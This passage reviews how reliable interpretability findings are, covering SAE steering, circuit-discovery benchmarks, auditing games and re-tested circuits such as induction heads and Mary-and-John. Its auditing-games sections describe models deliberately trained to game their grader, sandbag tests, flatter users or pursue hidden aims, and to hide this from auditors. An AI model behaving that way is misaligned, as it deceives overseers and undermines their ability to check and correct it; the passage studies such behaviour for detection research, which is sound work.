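Steering is also the usual check on SAE labels. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) reproduced the basic results of Anthropic's feature extraction and steering demonstrations, using the open model Llama 3.1 8B and public SAEs. A feature in layer 18 labelled as mentions of coffee responded to coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and responded more strongly to texts more closely related to coffee. Strengthening it changed the drink the model named as its favourite from a margarita to coffee.

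Other features did not match their labels. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" also responded to "coffin", because it detects the letters "coff". When the researchers suppressed the feature in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote about a casket instead. A feature labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences also responded to a photographer's exposure settings.

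In the coffin example, the feature's activity was consistent with its effect on the output, and only the label was wrong. A researcher who steered with the feature only on prompts about coffee would probably have concluded that the label was correct. The funeral sentence was a better test because the two descriptions predict different results for it.

Steering was also sensitive to the layer and strength used. It worked best in the middle layers, while steering in early layers tended to produce chaotic text and steering in late layers had little effect. The strength that worked varied from 2 for the coffee feature to 15 for a feature about hypothetical statements. Anyone who can adjust the layer and strength until the output looks right has several chances to confirm a wrong label. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample,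 so their results show that these failures are easy to find but not how common they are.

### Useful features and true descriptions

SAE features are often no better as tools than cruder alternatives, though we might expect them to be better if they were the model's real units. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a comparison of ways to control which language a model writes in. Adding the difference between languages' average activations scored 84.5, while the same approach with SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap. SAE features also looked less impressive as inputs to classifiers once researchers compared them with stronger classifiers trained on the original activations. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an open attempt to make a model talk obsessively about the Eiffel Tower, reports that even its improved steering method worked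 less well than asking for this in the prompt.

Some of these failures come from choosing the wrong features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) found that features that respond to a concept in the input steer poorly, even when they seem relevant, while features that promote the concept in the output steer much better. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) replaced the labels from a popular public catalogue with labels chosen by a different method. With the new labels, SAE steering matched a baseline that trains a small addition to the model's weights. Earlier SAE results had fallen far short of that baseline.

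A feature can be accurately described but useless for control, because a feature that responds to coffee doesn't necessarily make the model talk about coffee. Conversely, a classifier can work well with a feature that the model itself doesn't use, and patching a normally dormant direction can reliably change the output.

Natural language autoencoders show especially clearly that explanations can be useful without being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to investigate a model from an earlier study, which had learned in training to secretly exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers. Agents that could read the explanations could find the cause without seeing the training data, while access to an SAE did not reliably help. The explanations contained many false details, but the agents only needed a lead that they could follow up by questioning the model.

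## Testing the methods on networks whose mechanism is known

Researchers could tell whether the agents had found the cause of the model's cheating only because they already knew it. Testing a method on a network whose mechanism is known can also measure the method's error rates. A network with random weights has no learned mechanism, so researchers can only use it to measure how often a method produces false positives. If they know which parts of a network produce a behavior, they can count how many of those parts the method finds and how many other parts it wrongly includes, which gives both its power and its false-positive rate.

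### Building the answer into the network

Researchers can know a network's mechanism by writing it themselves. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. It turns steps that work on one token into MLPs and steps that move information between tokens into attention heads. It also gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream and orders the parts by their dependencies.

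For example, one program computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". Given "xacx", an MLP marks each x with 1 and every other character with 0 (1, 0, 0, 1), and an attention head averages the marks up to each position (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2). The residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the fraction.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that its search method, ACDC, fully recovers the circuits of toy compiled transformers when it replaces activations with zeros. But compiled transformers are very unlike trained ones, since most of their weights and activations are zero and no two variables share a direction.

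Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained networks to follow a chosen circuit. They assigned each step of the circuit to a component and trained the network to meet three conditions:

- The network gives the right outputs.
- Swapping an assigned component's activation between two inputs has the effect that the circuit implies.
- Swapping any other component's activation has no effect.

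Without the third condition, the network can meet the other two while unassigned components perform part of the computation. The collection has 86 networks, including one that follows a simplified version of the Mary-and-John circuit. In the example that Gupta and colleagues plot, the weights are distributed much like those of a normally trained network.

Even in these networks, the mechanism is not known with complete certainty. When Gupta and colleagues set components to zero instead of swapping activations, some components outside the circuits also affected the output. They say this may mean the circuits are not entirely correct, though it also fits the common view that zero ablation is unreliable.

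### How well searches find the true circuit

A search method usually gives each edge a score, and researchers keep the highest-scoring edges. The AUROC is then the probability that a random edge from the true circuit scores higher than a random edge from outside it.

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 networks. ACDC, which tests edges by patching and discards those that have little effect, did significantly better than three of the others. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effects of all edges at once from gradients, did poorly. The performance of EAP-IG, a refinement that averages the gradients over several steps between two inputs, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC's. Gupta and colleagues found that their training method left the networks with very small gradients, which might explain EAP's poor results.

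Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared more methods. MIB stands for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, and it has two tracks. The first is about finding circuits and the second is about finding variables inside activations. In the circuit track, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. Each method supplies circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and zero is best.

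Researchers can calculate both scores without knowing the true circuit, which is unknown for the benchmark's four ordinary language models. The benchmark also includes one network that Mueller and colleagues trained, in the style of InterpBench, to do the Mary-and-John task with a known circuit. The table compares each method's AUROC on that network with its CMD on the same task in GPT-2 small.

| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 small |
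|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP, optimised replacement values | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP, swapped activations | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Whole components, integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 |
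| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Whole components, plain gradients | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Exact patching has the best CMD and the worst AUROC. EAP-IG with steps between inputs, which Mueller and colleagues rank first overall, does slightly worse on the known circuit than any version of plain EAP. Excluding the random scores, the rank correlation between performance on the two measures is about −0.03. It rises to about 0.35 without exact patching, which was so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. With only one known circuit, the comparison is weak evidence that the two measures are unrelated, but it gives little support to the usual assumption that methods that find faithful circuits also find the right edges.

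### From an AUROC to a PPV

An AUROC summarises performance across all cutoffs, so we need a further assumption to get the power and false-positive rate at any one cutoff. If the scores of true and false edges follow normal distributions with equal variance, the best AUROC in the table, 0.81, corresponds to a power of 34% when $\alpha$ is 5%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 6.9.

| Prior odds for an edge | PPV |
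|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41% |
| 0.006 (a 200-edge circuit in GPT-2 small) | 4% |

In the second case, the search would return about 69 true edges and 1,615 false ones. A stricter cutoff with an $\alpha$ of 0.1% would raise the PPV to 17%, but the search would find only about six of the 200 true edges.

This is probably too pessimistic about the strongest edges, because the bell curves don't allow for the possibility that a few true edges score far above the rest. Results for whole components look better. In *CircuitKIT*'s test on GPT-2 small, three methods of the EAP family recovered 60% to 67% of the reference heads for the Mary-and-John task. Their overlap scores imply that they picked as many components as the reference contains, so the same share of their picks was in the reference. With 15 picks among 156 heads and MLPs, the lower figure means a power of 60% and an $\alpha$ of about 4%. However,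 people found the reference circuit with similar tools, so these figures measure agreement rather than accuracy. All three methods also scored perfectly on restoring the model's behaviour by patching, even though at least a third of their picks were not in the reference.

None of these figures is the PPV of a published explanation, which could be more or less reliable than its average edge. Small error rates compound, as with the seven roles in the Mary-and-John circuit. If 20 edges are each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all 20 are right is 12%, assuming independent errors, and that doesn't count any edges the search missed. But researchers often run more experiments on what a search returns before they publish, and a claim about the algorithm may still be right if a few edges are wrong.

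### Later scores, mostly without a known answer

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on the benchmark in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. There was no clear winner. A method that combines several existing ones had the best CPR, and one that discards edges whose effects change sign between samples did especially well on CMD. None of the new methods has a score on the known circuit. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) also uses CPR and CMD to compare its method with EAP and EAP-IG.

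The best CPR for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small was 2.43. Averaged over all circuit sizes, the circuits' preference for the right name, measured relative to the fully ablated model, was more than twice the full model's. This is a good result if the goal is to find the parts that help with a task, but a circuit that overshoots this much does not accurately describe the model.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness can identify the better of two circuits of the same size. They took the true circuits of ten InterpBench networks and made altered versions by replacing between one component and 75% of the components. They judged each circuit by how often it gave the same answer as the full network on new prompts when everything outside the circuit was replaced with activations from other prompts. Averaged over the ten networks,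 the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness in 3% of comparisons between a true circuit and an altered one when the faithfulness test also used activations from other prompts, 5% when it used averages, and 31% when it used zeros.

The last figure partly reflects how InterpBench networks are made, since their training guarantees the circuit only under swaps. The 3% makes the faithfulness test look more reliable than it is, because the test and the standard it was judged against used the same kind of replacement. Errors were more common when Geng and colleagues compared circuits that four search methods had found in ordinary language models. Even with matching replacements, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. Better search methods can't fix this, because a researcher who compares the results by faithfulness could still choose the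 wrong circuit.

The benchmark's second track starts from a variable that the model might compute, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. Each method is used to locate the variable in the activations, and its score is the share of swaps that change the output as expected. DAS, which trains directions for this purpose, did best. For the position variable in Gemma 2 2B, it averaged 77% across layers, compared with 63% for selected neurons and 51% for selected SAE features. Non-linear extensions of DAS scored higher in the competition, but Arad and colleagues warn that they are open to Sutter and colleagues' objection to non-linear maps.

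Nobody knows whether these variables exist in the models. When Mueller and colleagues looked for the carried 1 in two-digit addition, every method performed at chance in Gemma. The methods may all have missed the variable, or Gemma may not have it, so this track can't measure the methods' power.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden objective or behaviour, and another tries to identify it. In an early game described in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of four human teams discovered that a model was secretly pursuing high scores from the system that graded it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used ten models and asked a team to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests. Black-box access, which is limited to a model's inputs and outputs, was not enough to identify them. SAEs and probes showed promise,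 but the researchers tried them only after the game, when they knew which models were underperforming. Because only one team did the auditing, the game also couldn't provide a detection rate.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the game many times. They trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They used two ways of training in the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any was right.

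With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second language model to write many varied openings for the model under study to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. The five tools that read or changed activations did less well. They helped only on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession, where the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference for models that had learned from example conversations, and with the stronger training against confession they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

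Individual cases could look much more impressive. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and eight of 16 with an SAE. But two of the tools that needed no access to activations raised the number of successes to 15. In another case, the SAE showed features about the format of programming problems, a good clue that the model was cheating on coding tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

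These results measure power but not the false-positive rate, because every model had a planted behaviour and the agent could make up to nine wrong guesses without penalty. False leads did occur. When the agent steered models towards honesty, they often admitted to misalignment they didn't have. Measuring $\alpha$ would require models with nothing planted, and even then some of the agent's findings might be genuine quirks of the original Llama model rather than false positives.

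### How realistic planted mechanisms are

A planted behaviour may be much easier to find than one that a model picks up in ordinary training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models with narrow extra training, for example on false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original version on unrelated web text and averaged the difference between the two versions' activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these differences into words, which included "culinary" for the baking model. An agent that could see this evidence and ask five questions identified at least the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent limited to chat did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

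The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. Every training example concerns the same subject, so the model learns to represent that subject all the time. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents' average grades fell below the level for identifying the subject. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chat assistant left minimal traces or none. The 91% is therefore a poor guide to how well the method would work on a model whose bad behaviour came from broad training.

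Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, retrained 80 models that hide a decision rule, using a method that did less damage to their general abilities. They tried to recover the rules with several tools, including the logit lens, which translates activations from the middle of a model into words. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In a second collection of 19 models, its success had a correlation of 0.76 with the models' general knowledge. These correlations suggest, but do not prove, that some tools fail on planted behaviours because the training damaged the model.

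Gupta and colleagues accept that their networks are tiny and each performs only one task. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) matched the accuracy of leading methods on these networks using a regression that never intervenes on the network. This result would be more surprising in a model that performs many tasks, where parts can be active together without influencing each other. But Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the circuit even in such simple networks won't give faithful results in large language models.

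This is a good argument if the planted mechanism is at least as easy for the method to find as a natural one. That condition fails for the logit lens on damaged models, and for EAP if the unusually small gradients caused its failures. The argument is more convincing for the AuditBench models with the stronger training against confession. The tools that used activations did worse than chat alone on these models, even though Sheshadri and colleagues think narrow training may have made all their models easier to audit than ordinary ones. The tools' gains on the document-trained models are less likely to carry over to ordinary models, because training on documents about a single behaviour tends to leave readable traces. Half of the other models' training conversations were ordinary, which may have removed most of these traces.

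## What happened when well-known mechanisms were examined again

Planted mechanisms are an imperfect guide to natural ones, but researchers have also re-examined some well-known explanations of ordinary networks. Here, a claim counts as confirmed if it passed new tests that it could have failed, and as narrowed if it holds for fewer inputs, models or steps than the original work suggested. It counts as reinterpreted if the observations were correct but have a different explanation, and as overturned if the main conclusion was wrong.

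### Induction heads

When a token appears for the second time, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time and makes that token more likely to come next. For example, if a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", the head makes "Potter" more likely to follow. Researchers at Anthropic described these heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage and colleagues, 2021) and found them in much larger models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson and colleagues, 2022).

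The claim has held up partly because it is easy to test. Anyone can give a model the same random sequence of tokens twice and check where a head attends. The model can't have memorised the sequence, and a head that does something else will usually fail the test. The definition also describes what the head does instead of where it is, so it applies to any transformer. The prior odds were good too, because text often repeats itself.

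Induction heads have also appeared in studies of other model behaviors. Wang and colleagues came across them while tracing how GPT-2 small picks the right name, and *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* found that they help detect repeated names in GPT-2 medium.

Stronger claims about induction heads are less well supported. The published induction circuit in a two-layer model failed one of Shi and colleagues' tests because it usually did worse than the full model. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads produce most of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text, but their evidence for large models was correlational.

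### Mary and John with an extra Mary

The algorithm proposed for the Mary-and-John task gives no way to choose between two names when both are repeated, and Wang and colleagues had found that GPT-2 small makes more mistakes on such prompts. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* also ran the circuit alone on prompts of this type, first inserting "Mary was happy" between the two clauses and then adding another sentence about Mary. The table shows the average logit difference for 200 prompts of each kind.

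| Prompt | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Mary mentioned twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Mary mentioned three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The model still favours the right name by about eight to one when both names occur twice, so it isn't simply dropping the repeated name. The circuit does even better, but only because running it alone replaces everything outside it with averages. The circuit includes the connections that carry information about the second "John" to the Duplicate Token Heads, but not the ones for the second "Mary". The averages therefore remove the information about the second "Mary", and only "John" registers as repeated. S-Inhibition Head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit.

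The researchers searched again with the new prompts and found all 26 original heads and no new ones. Each extra mention of Mary added 10 connections to the original 110. The new circuits reproduced 77% to 79% of the model's logit difference. This is good evidence that the heads keep their roles, although the search used the original method and could have repeated that method's mistakes.

It is less clear how the model chooses between two repeated names. The model does better when Mary comes first, and one Previous Token Head attends mostly to whichever name came first. Two S-Inhibition Heads also still attend mainly to the second "John", and the study doesn't explain why. Even the original prompts may involve more than one circuit. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used SAE features to compare a sentence beginning with Mary with one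 beginning with John. The results largely agreed with the published heads, but the two sentences used somewhat different circuits.

The claims about which heads matter and what they do have held up, but the three-step algorithm describes the model's behavior on only a narrow set of prompts. Other researchers now rely on the roles assigned to these heads, so any mistake in them could affect later work too. For example, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) takes the roles as fixed to predict which heads will respond when someone changes two of the Name Movers.

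### The greater-than circuit

Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) traced this ability to a circuit that depends heavily on MLPs. Some MLP neurons suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, examined the task with circuit tracing, a method from Anthropic. Circuit tracing uses a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the SAE. The transcoder learns features that predict the outputs of the MLPs in the current layer and all later ones, whereas an SAE reconstructs activations. Researchers can then draw a graph of how the features influence one another on a given prompt.

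The most influential features promoted later years, but often without regard to the starting year. One favoured years above 60 whatever the input, so it would promote 62 even if the war began in year 90. Another was active only when the starting year was 11. A third promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. A fourth promoted even-numbered years when the starting year was odd, and in ordinary text it responded just before the second half of pairs like "pros and cons".

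GPT-2 may solve the task with a collection of special cases, or the transcoder may be splitting one smooth computation into pieces. Features that look wrong individually could still add up to the right answer. Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt, whereas Hanna and colleagues combined results from many, which may explain some of the oddities. The general claim that MLPs favour later years has held up. The complete circuit has held up less well, since Shi and colleagues could remove half its connections with little effect.

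### Where models store facts

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues (2022) studied how a model recalls facts such as which city the Space Needle is in. They used causal tracing, which involves patching activations into prompts where noise obscures the subject's name. The results pointed to MLPs in the middle layers, at the last token of the name. Meng and colleagues also edited one such MLP with a method they called ROME, and took its success as support for this location.

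*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested that inference. If tracing reveals where a fact is stored, editing should work best where the tracing effect is largest. But tracing did not help identify which MLP layer to edit when replacing a fact. Among the other kinds of edit tested, such as erasing or amplifying a fact, tracing results were related to success for only one, and even there, the layer edited was a much better predictor.

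This means that a successful edit isn't evidence of where a fact is stored. It doesn't rule out a role for the middle MLPs in recall, since a model could look up a fact in one place and still be easy to override in another. But the tracing evidence is also weaker now, because the peak in the middle layers almost disappeared when Zhang and Nanda replaced noise with a different name. The evidence still supports the more modest claim that these MLPs affect recall.

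### Two algorithms for combining permutations

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) studied small networks with one hidden layer. Each network is given two permutations, or reorderings, of five objects and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other. There are only 120 permutations, so researchers can test every possible pair.

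Mathematicians can represent each permutation $g$ by a matrix $\rho(g)$, chosen so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the permutations. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network looks up the matrices for its inputs $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\operatorname{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\right)$$

The trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, and here it is largest for the right answer. Scores from two kinds of matrix explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's logits. Removing the parts of the network that the algorithm needs destroyed the network's performance.

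In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They found that each neuron sorts permutations into classes, called cosets, by a property such as where the first object ends up. The neuron adds a number for the first input to a number for the second, and the two cancel when the combined permutation has a particular property, such as moving the first object to fifth place. With enough of these neurons, the network can identify the answer without multiplying matrices.

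Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number. They also proved that counting shared cosets would make the logits correlate with the trace, so much of the evidence for the matrix multiplication algorithm fits coset counting equally well. The network also became more accurate when neurons with a negative total output its absolute value instead of zero, a strange result that their account had predicted.

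*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) showed that both earlier teams had correctly described individual neurons but missed how the neurons work together. The matrices permute a small set of vectors, and each neuron uses a pair of them. This also explained why the networks learned one kind of four-by-four matrix much more often than another. The first kind needs five vectors and therefore 25 neurons, while the second needs at least ten vectors and 100 neurons.

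To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues wrote programs that use an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the program also measures how far the real network departs from the explanation. Across 100 networks, programs using the coset explanation never proved a minimum accuracy above 0%. Programs using the new explanation proved a minimum close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. In many of the failures, the researchers found specific ways the network departed from their explanation. A successful proof is stronger evidence for an explanation than a failed proof is against it, since the program may underestimate the network's accuracy.

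They also repeated the coset study's interventions on a network that couldn't have been using the coset algorithm, and got results in the same direction. The interventions may therefore have a high false-positive rate for this kind of mistake, although one network isn't enough to estimate it.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) presents the dispute as one between two peer-reviewed papers that were each partly right. The observations about neurons held up, but the proposed algorithms did not, at least as complete explanations. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) now treats the two accounts as unified. The original paper also found that the kinds of matrix a network uses vary with its random seed. This finding has held up well, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) also reports it.

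A similar argument arose over modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so that 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Networks place each number $a$ on a circle:

$$E_a = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi f a}{n},\ \sin\frac{2\pi f a}{n}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of positions on the clock and $f$ is how many times the numbers wind round the circle. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that the "clock" algorithm adds the angles to get $E_{a+b}$, which requires multiplication, while the "pizza" algorithm just adds the two points, $E_a + E_b$. Earlier researchers had found the clock, but *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) showed that very similar networks often use the pizza, and that changing a network's width or the strength of its attention can abruptly switch it from one to the other.

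The clock explanation therefore holds for some networks that learn the task, but not all. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and the algorithm found in the other networks are both versions of one more abstract algorithm, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. If so, two networks can share an algorithm at one level of detail and differ at another, and a claim that they "use the same algorithm" is true or false only once the level is specified.

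### Planning in poetry

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. When a poem's first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the ending, but only when done at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding a feature for a different word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. The researchers found planning features in only about half of the poems they examined.

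Outsiders can't repeat this experiment exactly, because the model and its transcoder are private. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried a similar one on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights, using prompts that ended just before the rhyming word. As in the original, the intervention worked at only one position, but that position was nearly always the last token of the prompt and never a line break. In all 247 combinations of poem and feature with a clear effect, the intervention worked best at the last token.

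Random features also had their largest effects at the last token, though these effects were much smaller. An intervention there can influence the next word directly, so a single effective position is poor evidence of planning.

A model that is about to write the rhyme has little left to plan, so Jacopin also stopped the prompts at the line break and let the models write the whole last line. With one Gemma model and transcoder, the added word, "around", became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out." The line still ended with the rhyme the poem called for.

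The intervention raised the number of lines ending in the rhyme group of "around" from 21 to 38 out of 720, but this count included lines that repeated the inserted word. Among lines that did not contain that word, the number fell from 17 to 0. Jacopin chose this stricter count after seeing the data.

These tests relied on features that directly promote a word, so they might miss a more abstract plan. Jacopin therefore took pairs of poems that were identical except for the word ending the third line, and copied the model's entire state at the line break from one to the other. If the line break held a plan for the rhyme, the rhyme should have changed. It changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention, a difference within the range of chance. The experiment could have detected a rate as low as 1.4%, but it covered only Gemma, because the Llama model didn't rhyme reliably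 enough.

Researchers have therefore reproduced the effect of the intervention in open models, but not the planning mechanism. This doesn't refute the claim about Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is far larger than those models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found signs of planning in the Qwen3 family and argue that planning emerges as models grow. The claim that language models in general plan their rhymes is too broad, at least for small models.

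### The neuron for cats and cars

A polysemantic neuron is one that seems to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues published a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They explained this as superposition, meaning that a network with fewer neurons than features stores unrelated features in overlapping combinations of neurons, which later layers can separate. This idea is a large part of why researchers train SAEs instead of studying neurons directly.

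Cammarata, now at Goodfire, has since rejected the explanation that the network was storing a car signal in its dog neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that no later part of the network reads a car signal back out of those neurons. Without that step, there is no reason to think the network was storing one there. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit with the structure that explanation requires.

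Other evidence comes from retraining the classifier with an improved architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret before, and 99% to 100% were afterward. Cammarata also found, across a 300-fold range of network sizes, that smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. Superposition implies that smaller networks should instead mix more unrelated concepts.

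Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to respond to a mixture of things began with one and gradually came to respond to related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This explanation is sensible if we can observe the change during training. But a researcher with enough imagination could link almost any two things a neuron responds to, so the explanation needs a test that could show it is wrong.

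*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) offers more systematic evidence from a Qwen model with 35 billion weights. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and a second model used these descriptions to tell texts that activated a neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. Comparing against random texts makes this a fairly easy test, as it does for SAE labels. More impressively, a model used the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Simulating a neuron from its description also repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing it. These simulations covered the neuron's strong activations. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons really are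 polysemantic.

The main published criticism concerns the choice of texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) says that interpretability matters most when a model does something unexpected, and asks how well the descriptions would work on jailbreaks, nonsense, system prompts, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. testingthewaters also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

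An older objection is that the cat-and-car neuron was never good evidence for superposition. As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains, a network could store its features at right angles, with no overlap, but in directions that don't line up with its neurons. Each neuron would then respond to several features. The neuron does respond to both cats and cars, but this is now much weaker evidence for superposition. Whether superposition is rare in other networks is a separate question, and most of the evidence that it is rare comes from a single company and is only weeks old.

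### Can models notice an injected thought?

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), from Anthropic, tested whether models can report on their own activations. The researchers found a direction for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to Claude's activations. They told the model that someone might have injected a thought and asked whether it noticed one. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials and almost never reported an injected thought when there was none.

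This is better evidence than it may seem. Injecting a direction for capital letters should make a model talk about capital letters, but there is no obvious reason it should make the model say that something has been injected. In some cases, the model also said it had noticed something and only then named the concept.

An attempt to repeat the experiment on Llama 3.1 405B had no successes in 400 trials and no false alarms in 80 controls. With weak injections the model wrote normally but didn't mention the concept, and with strong ones it named the concept but wrote nonsense. If Llama's true success rate were close to 20%, 400 failures in 400 trials would be practically impossible. However, the trials used only two concepts, and the model ran with compressed weights, which could have interfered with the injections.

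One explanation is that Anthropic's training gives Claude an ability that Llama lacks, though outsiders can't easily test this. Another is that models can detect that something is unusual without knowing which concept was injected, and then make one up. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reproduced the detection result in two very large open models, controlling for a general tendency to say yes. But the models' wrong guesses about the concept were unrelated to the true one, and the most common wrong guess for both was "apple". The Llama experiment required the model to both detect the injection and name the right concept, so it would have counted detection alone as a failure.

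*Latent Introspection* (2026) tested whether a Qwen model with 32 billion weights keeps information about a concept injected during the first part of a conversation. The injection stopped before the model was asked about the concept. The model then had to pick the concept's number from a shuffled list, so a tendency to repeat related words would not have helped. Its choices still carried some information about which concept had been injected. But the injections also changed its answers to unrelated, confusing questions by up to 25.8 percentage points, so part of the apparent detection may be general disruption.

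These two results may be compatible, since a faint trace of a concept could help a model choose it from a list without being enough for the model to name it unprompted. Injecting a concept clearly changes what some models report about themselves. The detection result has been replicated outside Anthropic, but the claim that sufficiently large, trained models can generally both detect and identify an injected thought has not been.

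### Why famous cases are not a random sample

The table gives the outcome for each claim, along with the strongest part that survived.

| Original claim | Outcome | Strongest surviving claim |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads continue repeated sequences | Confirmed | A role, across many models |
| 26 heads choose between Mary and John by dropping the repeated name | Narrowed | The roles of the heads |
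| A circuit in GPT-2 small favours later years | Narrowed | The role of some MLPs |
| Tracing a fact shows where to edit it | Overturned | Middle MLPs affect recall |
| Networks combine permutations by multiplying matrices | Reinterpreted | What can be read from the neurons |
| Networks add on a circle with the clock algorithm | Narrowed | An algorithm, in some networks |
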